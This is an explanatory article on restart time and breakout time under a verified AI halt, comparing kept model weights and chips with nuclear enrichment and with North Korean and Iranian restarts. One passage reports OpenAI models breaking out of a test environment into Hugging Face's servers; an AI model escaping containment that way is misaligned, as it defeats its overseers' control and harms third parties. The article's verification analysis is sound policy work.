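# Restart time and breakout time after a verified AI halt when model weights are kept

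## What are restart time and breakout time?

Restart time and breakout time measure how quickly a state or company could undo a *halt*, which is an agreement to stop running advanced AI models, training new ones, or both. *Restart time* runs from a decision to resume until the halted service is running again at a specified share of its former scale. *Breakout time* runs from a decision to break the agreement until the violator reaches a specified decisive result, such as a dangerous capability or a lead that rivals cannot overcome. A state or company that keeps its trained models and computer chips during a halt still has most of what it needs to end the halt.

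### What a shutdown leaves behind

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called *model weights*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process called *training* sets the weights. Thousands of specialised chips work through a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights little by little until the model does its tasks well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called *inference*.

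Inference does not change a model's weights. When a company switches a model off, the chips go idle, but the weights remain in files on a disk. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. To restart the model, its owner has to load the files onto suitable chips and rebuild the service around them, but does not have to train anything.

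The chips matter as well as the weights. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the word *compute* covers both the specialised chips and the number of operations they perform. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, which makes an inspector's job harder because machines that answer customers' questions this week could help train a successor model next week. In the scheme of Scher and colleagues, monitoring therefore starts with determining whether the chips are doing inference or training.

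### Halting a service, a model or training

A halt of public service cuts off a model's customers, but the developer may keep using the model in-house. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

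A halt of all running is stricter, because nobody inside or outside the company may use the model. OpenAI did this to a single system in July 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in its disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal research prototype, and restricted it from research access. But the weights still exist, and whoever holds the key can decrypt them.

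A training halt stops the development of new models but leaves existing ones in use. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. The most detailed proposal for this type of halt is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It would let people keep using the models they already had, but would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

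Whether a training halt is enough depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues say their scheme must begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research, they say an agreement must also control inference, and they expect those controls to be more invasive. Such a model seems less remote now than when they wrote. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If so, a model left running for customers can also do the research that the halt was meant to stop. Barnett and Scher define a halt broadly enough to cover pre-training (the long first stage of training), post-training (the later refinements) and deployment.

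### Why a restart is not yet a breakout

Suppose two states, one six months behind the other in AI development, stop running and training all AI models, and inspectors confirm it. Later, the trailing state decides to cheat. It loads its old weights onto its old chips, and its ministries have their model back after a restart time of only days. But that model is still six months behind the best one its rival has in storage. To get ahead, the cheater must resume development and pass the level at which its rival stopped.

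In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower slows down as it gets closer. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leading laboratories. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, leaving the follower to rely mostly on its own, slower research. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which in effect treats the catch-up time as equal to the existing lead. Gan's mechanism is a fair reason to think that six months is too short, but the 12 months is not a measurement. Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, and fits the model to them, so the 81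 percent also depends on those assumptions.

Catching up with the leader may not be decisive either. In one run of Gan's model, the follower starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader observes the pause throughout. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, in month 39.6. The breakout time in this run is about a year if breaking out means gaining a temporary lead, which a state might use for a military or cyber advantage, but the follower never breaks out if it means reaching the final milestone first. A breakout time is therefore meaningful only with a definition of breaking out, which people who quote one often omit.

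Breakout time is a term from nuclear diplomacy that became widely known through the 2015 deal with Iran. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) brought it into the discussion of AI by comparing uranium enrichment to model training. The paper defines nuclear breakout time as the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. It also notes that the analogy is limited, because nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which lets a moderately skilled person skip the computation that training required.

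MIRI then adapted the term for AI. Barnett and Scher's glossary, from May 2025, defines it as the time a country would need "to develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in breach of an agreement. The draft treaty of November 2025 uses it more narrowly, for the time other countries have to stop a country that violates the agreement and tries to build *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues raise the term because they concede that leaving chips in existence, as their draft does, could make this time too short. The narrower sense is more useful because, under the glossary's wording, merely switching a forbidden model back on could count as a breakout, which would obscure the difference between having last year's model again and having a decisive lead.

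The difference between restart and breakout can also shrink in practice. In Gan's model, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the highest capability level as at the lowest, because better models help more with research. If a state's stored model is already good at AI research, restarting it is a large first step of the breakout.

### The delays on the other side

A breakout time of 12 months is long or short depending on how quickly the other parties can detect a violation and respond to it. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a violation until another party has a finding it is ready to act on, which may come well after the first suspicion. *Response delay* is the time from that finding until a countermeasure takes effect.

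Arms control has long used this division. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms, which treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. A government can be good at collecting information and poor at the other two. For example, satellite images of an active data centre are of little use if the cabinet takes six months to agree on what they mean.

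In the 12-month example, if the honest side needs five months to reach a firm finding and three to respond, it has four to spare. If the finding takes ten months, the response comes a month too late, even though the honest side detected the cheating. The response might be sanctions or sabotage. In Gan's model, the honest side responds by resuming its own programme, so its response delay is the time it needs to restart. Keeping the weights therefore speeds up both the cheater's restart and the honest side's response.

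### Nothing running today, and nothing running next month

Inspectors can in principle establish that a data centre is idle by checking the power it draws, looking at the machines and reading the logs. But these checks only show that it was idle on the day of the visit. The weights are still on the disk and the chips are still in their racks, so the owner could decide to restart it. Verifying that a data centre is idle therefore does little to ensure that it stays idle.

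Diplomats usually try to make agreements last through legal terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers two such terms. A fixed time limit is trivial to verify, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to resume work at full speed. A withdrawal clause requires a party to give notice before it leaves. The paper compares possible notice periods with the time needed to build a data centre, which is about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

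Construction time is a sensible measure for a party that has to build a data centre from scratch, but a party with an idle data centre and stored weights has nothing to build. In that case, the notice period depends entirely on the party keeping its word. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own draft, whose methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The draft relies on enforcement for those.

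Continuous monitoring can catch a restart that happens after a single inspection would have ended. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Monitoring shortens the detection delay but doesn't lengthen breakout time. To lengthen it, the parties would have to give up either the weights or free use of the hardware. Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's scenario, the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and the follower's breakout time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

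Barnett and Scher expect AI to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before the point at which progress has to stop. Halting all use of AI would immediately deprive hospitals, banks and armies of it. In a country whose economy depends on these systems, the finance ministry will want a short restart time so that the country could have them back soon if the agreement collapsed. The defence ministry will want the rival to have a long breakout time. If both countries keep everything, these aims conflict, because measures that shorten restart time also tend to shorten breakout time.

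### Pauses in the politics of 2026

Until recently, only a few specialists discussed this topic. In June 2026 Anthropic set out the case for a conditional pause, which an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes as a simultaneous suspension by leading laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary of the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres in between. Because the plan sets a restart date, it raises the questions about time defined in this section.

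The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option to pause but "they don't want a pause". In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), and called coordinated pacing probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

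Amodei (2026), the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, rejects a halt. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He instead proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

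Current proposals mostly concern slower training, and a verified shutdown of everything is still too radical for the companies to endorse. But a slowdown between rivals needs much of the same verification, because each side has to know how far the other could get before anyone noticed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, therefore advises the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

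## How is breakout time calculated in nuclear agreements?

Nuclear breakout time is the minimum time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts calculate it by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which the state's machines can do that work.

Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the two isotopes partly separate, and a linked group of centrifuges (a *cascade*) raises the share of uranium-235 step by step. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the usual levels as under 5 percent for power reactors, 20 percent for some research reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

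Engineers measure enrichment effort in *separative work units*, or SWU. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by their running time and by the separative power of each. Rearranging that gives the formula:

breakout time = SWU still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

### How the Iran deal reached one year

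The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran's agreement with six major powers and the European Union, limited both parts of this fraction. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, all at its Natanz plant. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at a second site, Fordow, where they stood idle or spun without uranium. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level.

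The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates breakout time from centrifuge output. Production data from Natanz show that an IR-1 centrifuge delivered about 0.79 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would deliver about 4,000 SWU a year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU, so the breakout time is 12 months.

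That result depends as much on the cap on the uranium stock as on the cap on centrifuges. If Iran had started with enough uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, only 955 SWU would have remained, and the same 5,060 centrifuges would have finished in 2.9 months. Iran would have needed 1,053 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride to do this, more than three times what the deal allowed. Before the deal, Iran had 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium and 19,000 centrifuges, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). If the deal had removed almost three-quarters of the centrifuges but left the stock alone, Iran would have stayed within three months of having enough material for a bomb.

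Two reputable estimates put breakout time at about 12 months, but the figure is less solid than it looks because their agreement is partly due to differences that cancel out. The Washington Institute, a think tank on the Middle East, assumes more uranium than the Wisconsin Project. Enriching it takes 5,000 SWU, and the institute uses the US estimate that each IR-1 delivered 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. Iran's own figure of 0.66 would have made the breakout time 18 months. Combining the Wisconsin Project's smaller quantity of uranium with the top of the US range gives nine and a half months.

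The simple formula also leaves out practical problems, such as broken machines and time lost rearranging cascades. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard use computer simulation results to correct for these and get 12.4 months for the day the deal took effect. They assume that Iran could reinstall its stored IR-1s during the breakout, but that about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m centrifuges would stay in storage. They think Iran would be more likely to reinstall the IR-2ms too, which they expect would take three months and reduce the breakout time to seven or eight months. The US Department of Energy did not count the IR-2ms. An AI halt that puts chips in storage would raise the same problem, because a cheater that could retrieve its stored chips could add them to its capacity.

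Negotiators first chose a breakout time of one year and then looked for limits that would produce it. Defense One reports that the US team had instructions to extend breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official at the time, as later explaining that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". It therefore had to cover both the detection delay and the response delay. The year was based on an estimate of how fast governments would act, not on a property of uranium, so a different estimate would have produced a different limit on centrifuges.

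### The same sum with uranium at 60 percent

By June 2025, after the deal had unravelled, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, calculate that 33.6 kilograms of this material and 96 SWU are enough for one weapon. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal permitted would deliver about 11 SWU a day, so in principle they could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in nine days. The breakout time for the same machines, calculated with the same formula, drops from a year to little more than a week because the starting material is different. Iran's actual plants could deliver about 130 SWU a day by June 2025, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

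Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 60 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms. To go on to 90 percent, which is weapons grade, it has to remove only about four more. Goldston estimates that Iran had put about 55,330 separative work units (SWU) into its 60 percent stock and needed only 564 more to bring all of it to weapons grade, so 99 percent of the work was already done. At that point even a small hidden plant is enough. A single cascade of 175 advanced IR-6 centrifuges could produce enough uranium for a weapon every 25 days.

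By one argument, Iran's breakout time had already reached zero. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* argues that 60 percent enriched uranium can be used directly in a relatively compact bomb, and that Iran could easily have modified its designs to use it. On that view, analysts who counted the days needed to reach 90 percent were using too high a threshold.

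### How inspectors turn conversion times into schedules

The IAEA uses a related calculation to decide how often to inspect. The calculation is based on the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA safeguards glossary of 2022 defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount includes material lost in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished bomb.

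For each kind of material the agency then estimates a *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, from the conversion plant to the explosives. The IAEA glossary of 2001 says that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and sets *timeliness goals* to suit:

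| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

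Inspectors therefore visit a store of separated plutonium much more often than a store of reactor fuel. Even so, a state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly visit could have its bomb parts before the next one. The agency may relax the goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It now plans inspections around each state's possible routes to a bomb.

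The idea that the schedule depends on the form in which a party keeps its material is useful for an AI halt. A lab that keeps finished weights on a disk beside working chips belongs at the top of the table, because the weights need no conversion.

### Criticisms of the measure

Breakout time ends when a state has enough enriched gas for a bomb. The state still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says these steps would take several months or longer. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but two years to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says that confusing these two timelines exaggerates how close the danger is and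 can be used to justify military strikes.

Albright and Burkhard reply that a state would probably do the remaining work at secret sites, where outsiders might notice nothing until a test explosion. That would make enrichment the last stage that others can reliably see and stop, so a measure meant for planning a response should end there. The omission also mattered less than it seems in Iran's case, because when the deal was concluded, US intelligence expected the other steps to take a year as well and assumed that Iran could carry them out while it enriched.

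A related objection is that no state would risk war for a single untested bomb. This objection was strong in 2016, when the centrifuges Iran was permitted would have needed about five years to make material for five bombs from natural uranium. It was much weaker by 2025, when Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five bombs in about a week.

The more damaging criticism is that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought a covert route more likely. Even before the deal, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that Washington was not demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a hypothetical covert plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges and a supply of low-enriched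 uranium would have a breakout time of 3.1 months. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that the machines would fit into about twice the area of a professional ice hockey rink.

Supporters of the deal answered that its inspections addressed this danger. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both. This is a good answer as long as inspectors have access, but a breakout time calculated for declared plants still doesn't cover secret ones. Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites to build a bomb quickly, probably because it would risk detection and attack. Inspection may have deterred countries from doing this, which would give a cheater more reason to try another route.

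Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. The Arms Control Association points out that every country has a breakout time, including those with no interest in a bomb. Iran's fell from about 12 months to between three and six months in the year to June 2020, with no sign that its leaders had decided to build a weapon. Albright and Burkhard call their figure a credible worst case for a risk to which nobody can assign probabilities, and do not offer it as a forecast. Negotiators had a more practical reason to use breakout time. They could write a limit on centrifuges into an agreement and send inspectors to count them, which they could not do with intentions.

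### Where chips and weights fit

Writers on AI disagree about which part of the nuclear fuel cycle a chip resembles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens training to enrichment and chips to the uranium fed into it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes guarding advanced chips like enriched uranium, since both are hard to make and the amount of either largely determines how powerful the result is. These comparisons suit export controls, which aim to restrict who can get a scarce input.

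A halt between rivals that already have everything they need to train a model calls for a different comparison. Chips are like centrifuges because they do work at a certain rate without being used up, and weights are like an enriched stock because they hold the results of past work. The breakout formula then applies to a training run. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at 4 × 10^24 operations, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. If the state has kept the finished weights, it does not need to repeat the run.

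For a real AI breakout, though, nobody knows how many operations lie between today's best model and a decisive lead, whereas physics fixes the number of SWU between natural uranium and a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its score on standard tests. That is a good reason to monitor compute, but the correlation describes existing models. A negotiator can't use it to work out how much more compute would produce a dangerous one, or how far better methods could reduce that amount. The rate of work is uncertain too, because a chip's speed is easy to measure but the research progress it yields is not. For the IR-1 centrifuge, analysts had more than a decade of IAEA reports, and the United States reportedly ran its own cascade to check the numbers.

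Weights are also much harder to limit than uranium. Under the deal, Iran had to sell its surplus abroad or dilute it to the natural level, so it no longer had the enriched material. A lab can hand over a copy of its weights and keep another. A state that hides 5 percent of its uranium may have too little for a bomb, but a lab that hides one copy of its weights still has the entire model, so the significant quantity for weights is a single copy.

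Inspectors also cannot find an undeclared copy of model weights by measuring what remains, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. In nuclear accountancy, inspectors compare a state's records with the material on hand to find a shortfall. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a 90 percent chance of detection where the agency wants high assurance, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent or less.

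The comparison with an enriched stock also leaves out changes in the rate of work. Highly enriched uranium shortens the remaining work, but it does not make a centrifuge spin faster. A capable AI model can shorten the remaining work, because it is the starting point for its successor, and can also speed up the research, as in Gan's model. Dividing the remaining work by today's rate would then give too long an estimate.

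The comparison between chips and centrifuges holds up better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain, but are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes Baker's argument that focusing verification on chips may reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before. An agreement would have to limit total output as well as the number of chips, because newer machines do more work. According to Lincy and Milhollin, an IR-6 centrifuge does about eight times the work of an IR-1, so it made sense for the Iran deal to specify the type of centrifuge.

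Chips and centrifuges differ most in scale. The Wisconsin Project estimates that fuelling Iran's only power reactor would have taken about 100,000 SWU a year. The deal left Iran with capacity for about 4,000, which Iran could accept partly because Russia had a contract to supply the reactor's fuel. The deal therefore capped an industry that had never reached commercial scale and that Iran did not yet need. The leading AI states already have chips on a commercial scale, and their companies and public services use them every day. A cap as tight as Iran's would mean giving up most of that computing capacity.

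The limits on Iran also held its enrichment capacity steady for ten years, so one target could apply throughout. In Gan's scenario, the follower's catch-up time shrinks even while everyone complies. Gan therefore concludes that a fixed standard for response will fail, and that a longer pause needs a standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or further safeguards. A leader that takes eight months to respond to a violation would be safe throughout the first year but too slow by the end of the second, when the follower could catch up in less than six months.

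## How fast did halted nuclear programmes restart?

North Korea and Iran have both halted nuclear work under inspection, kept the equipment and later restarted it. Plants they had left intact were running again between four days and eleven weeks after the government announced its decision. The true restart times are probably somewhat longer, because each government must have decided before the announcement.

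### The Yongbyon freeze

Yongbyon is the centre of North Korea's plutonium programme. A small five-megawatt reactor there turns part of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the used fuel rods. In October 1994, under the Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the plant that made the fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors in return. North Korea dismantled nothing, and more than 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in a pond at the reactor with their plutonium still inside.

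The IAEA kept inspectors in the country throughout the eight-year freeze. They put seals on the equipment and, according to an IAEA account, had 15 cameras recording continuously.

The freeze ended because of a separate programme to enrich uranium. In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to running it in secret. The consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants.

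The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed almost day by day. On 21 December the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor. Over the next three days they cut the seals at the fuel pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, and told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that they had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor by 26 December. The last two inspectors left on 31 December. In late February 2003 US officials said that the reactor was running. This was eleven weeks after the announcement and roughly when North Korea had said it would restart.

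Bush administration officials admitted that the intensity of North Korea's moves in December had surprised them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). After eight years of monitoring, they knew the state of the nuclear facilities well but had little idea what North Korea would do next.

North Korea got more plutonium from the spent fuel in its storage pond than from the reactor. Hecker (2008), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, put the reactor's output at six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. The fuel rods that the freeze had left in the pond held years of the reactor's past output, enough for several bombs. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing them by the end of June 2003, about six months after cutting the seals.

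But the freeze did lasting damage to the two unfinished reactors, which would have made far more plutonium than the small working one. Hecker judged in 2008 that neither unfinished reactor appeared salvageable, so North Korea could not expand its plutonium production for another five to ten years. Stopping construction therefore set the programme back much further than switching off the working reactor.

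### Disablement in 2007 and 2008

Negotiators tried to make the next halt harder to reverse. In February 2007 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to close Yongbyon again, and it shut the plants in July. The IAEA finished sealing them on 10 August. The plants were then only on standby, and slides from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describe their condition as "readily reversible".

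The six governments then agreed on *disablement*, a step between sealing a plant and demolishing it. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* defines it as altering the facilities so that North Korea would need extra time and effort to use them again. The negotiators were in effect trying to set a restart time. In October they agreed on temporary steps at three plants by the end of 2007, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

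The Arms Control Association's *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear* reported that one of the first steps was to cut the chains of the cranes that moved used fuel at North Korea's reprocessing plant. At the fuel plant, workers were to remove three dissolving tanks, seven conversion furnaces, two casting furnaces and eight lathes. Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008) lists all of this equipment for "removal and storage", so North Korea would keep it. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited reporters. The United States said eight of 11 disablement tasks were complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished*.

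Hecker estimated in March 2008 that North Korea would need six to 18 months to return to its former plutonium output, depending on how far the disablement went. He also suggested letting it reprocess the latest load of fuel under IAEA supervision and then shipping out the 12 kilograms of plutonium. That would have been simpler than moving 50,000 kilograms of highly radioactive rods, but the rods stayed where they were.

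North Korea began to reverse the disablement in August 2008, complaining that the United States had not taken it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had the IAEA remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. The United States took it off the list in October, and North Korea resumed the disablement. On 14 April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it would reactivate everything at Yongbyon. By its own account, it was reprocessing the stored rods 11 days later.

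The reactor stayed off for another four years. On 2 April 2013, North Korea announced that it would put Yongbyon's facilities to new use, which included restarting the reactor (IAEA, 2018). By late August, satellite images showed steam, a sign that the reactor was running. North Korea had not needed to rebuild the cooling tower it demolished on television, because it cooled the reactor with water from the nearby Kuryong River, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

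### Iran's suspension of 2003 to 2006

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment. It stopped its pilot plant at Natanz, where it had been preparing a cascade of 164 centrifuges, but kept the machines. But Iran went on making centrifuge parts and working on a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that engineers had been installing equipment at Isfahan during the talks with the Europeans. A second agreement, in November 2004, extended the suspension to making centrifuge parts and to the work at Isfahan.

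Inspectors had unusually good access in this period because Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which opens more places and records to the IAEA than a basic safeguards agreement does. Iran did this from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart its Isfahan plant, and a week later workers fed in the first ore concentrate. Enrichment took longer to restart. Iran gave notice on 3 January 2006, removed the seals at Natanz a week later and put uranium gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February. It moved on to ten centrifuges within days. In April it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent. Restarting therefore took 39 days from the notice for one centrifuge and about 14 weeks for a full cascade.

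### Leaving the 2015 deal step by step

The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment without ending it. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the caps one after another. The IAEA verified the first breaches in July 2019.

The fastest restart was at Fordow, the underground site where the deal had barred uranium from the centrifuges. Rouhani, by then president, announced on 5 November 2019 that Iran would feed gas into them, and they were enriching uranium by 9 November. Iran also began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021, and to 60 percent that April, within days of notifying the IAEA.

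Breakout time shrank much more slowly, because Iran had to accumulate enriched uranium and install better centrifuges. It was still three to six months in June 2020, but a State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran could restart an idle plant in four days but needed about 32 months from its first breaches to cut its breakout time from a year to as little as a week. Other governments could follow much of this in the IAEA's quarterly reports.

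Returning to the deal would not have fully reversed the decline in breakout time. State Department officials said it would have lengthened but stayed below a year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) counts skills as well as technology in a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors can't seal skills as they can equipment. A state that broke an AI halt for a year and then rejoined it would likewise keep what its researchers had learned.

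Inspectors saw less and less as the breakout time fell. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring that the deal required and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Since then, the IAEA has not had access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges.

### What outsiders know about Iran since the attacks

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel began a second round of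 attacks on 28 February 2026.

Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast Iran can do it, and both are now guesses. The IAEA had verified almost all of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium before the first attacks, but it cannot say how large the stock is now, what it consists of or where it is, or how many centrifuges Iran has. It also does not know the precise location of a fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

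Satellite images provide only some of the missing information. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

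Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to Middle East Eye's (2026) summary of a Reuters report. Afterwards they put it at nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change that estimate. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) explains that the later attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. The leaked figures cover both enrichment and building the device, but don't show how much of the added time comes from each. In October the Congressional Research Service still called the current timeline unclear.

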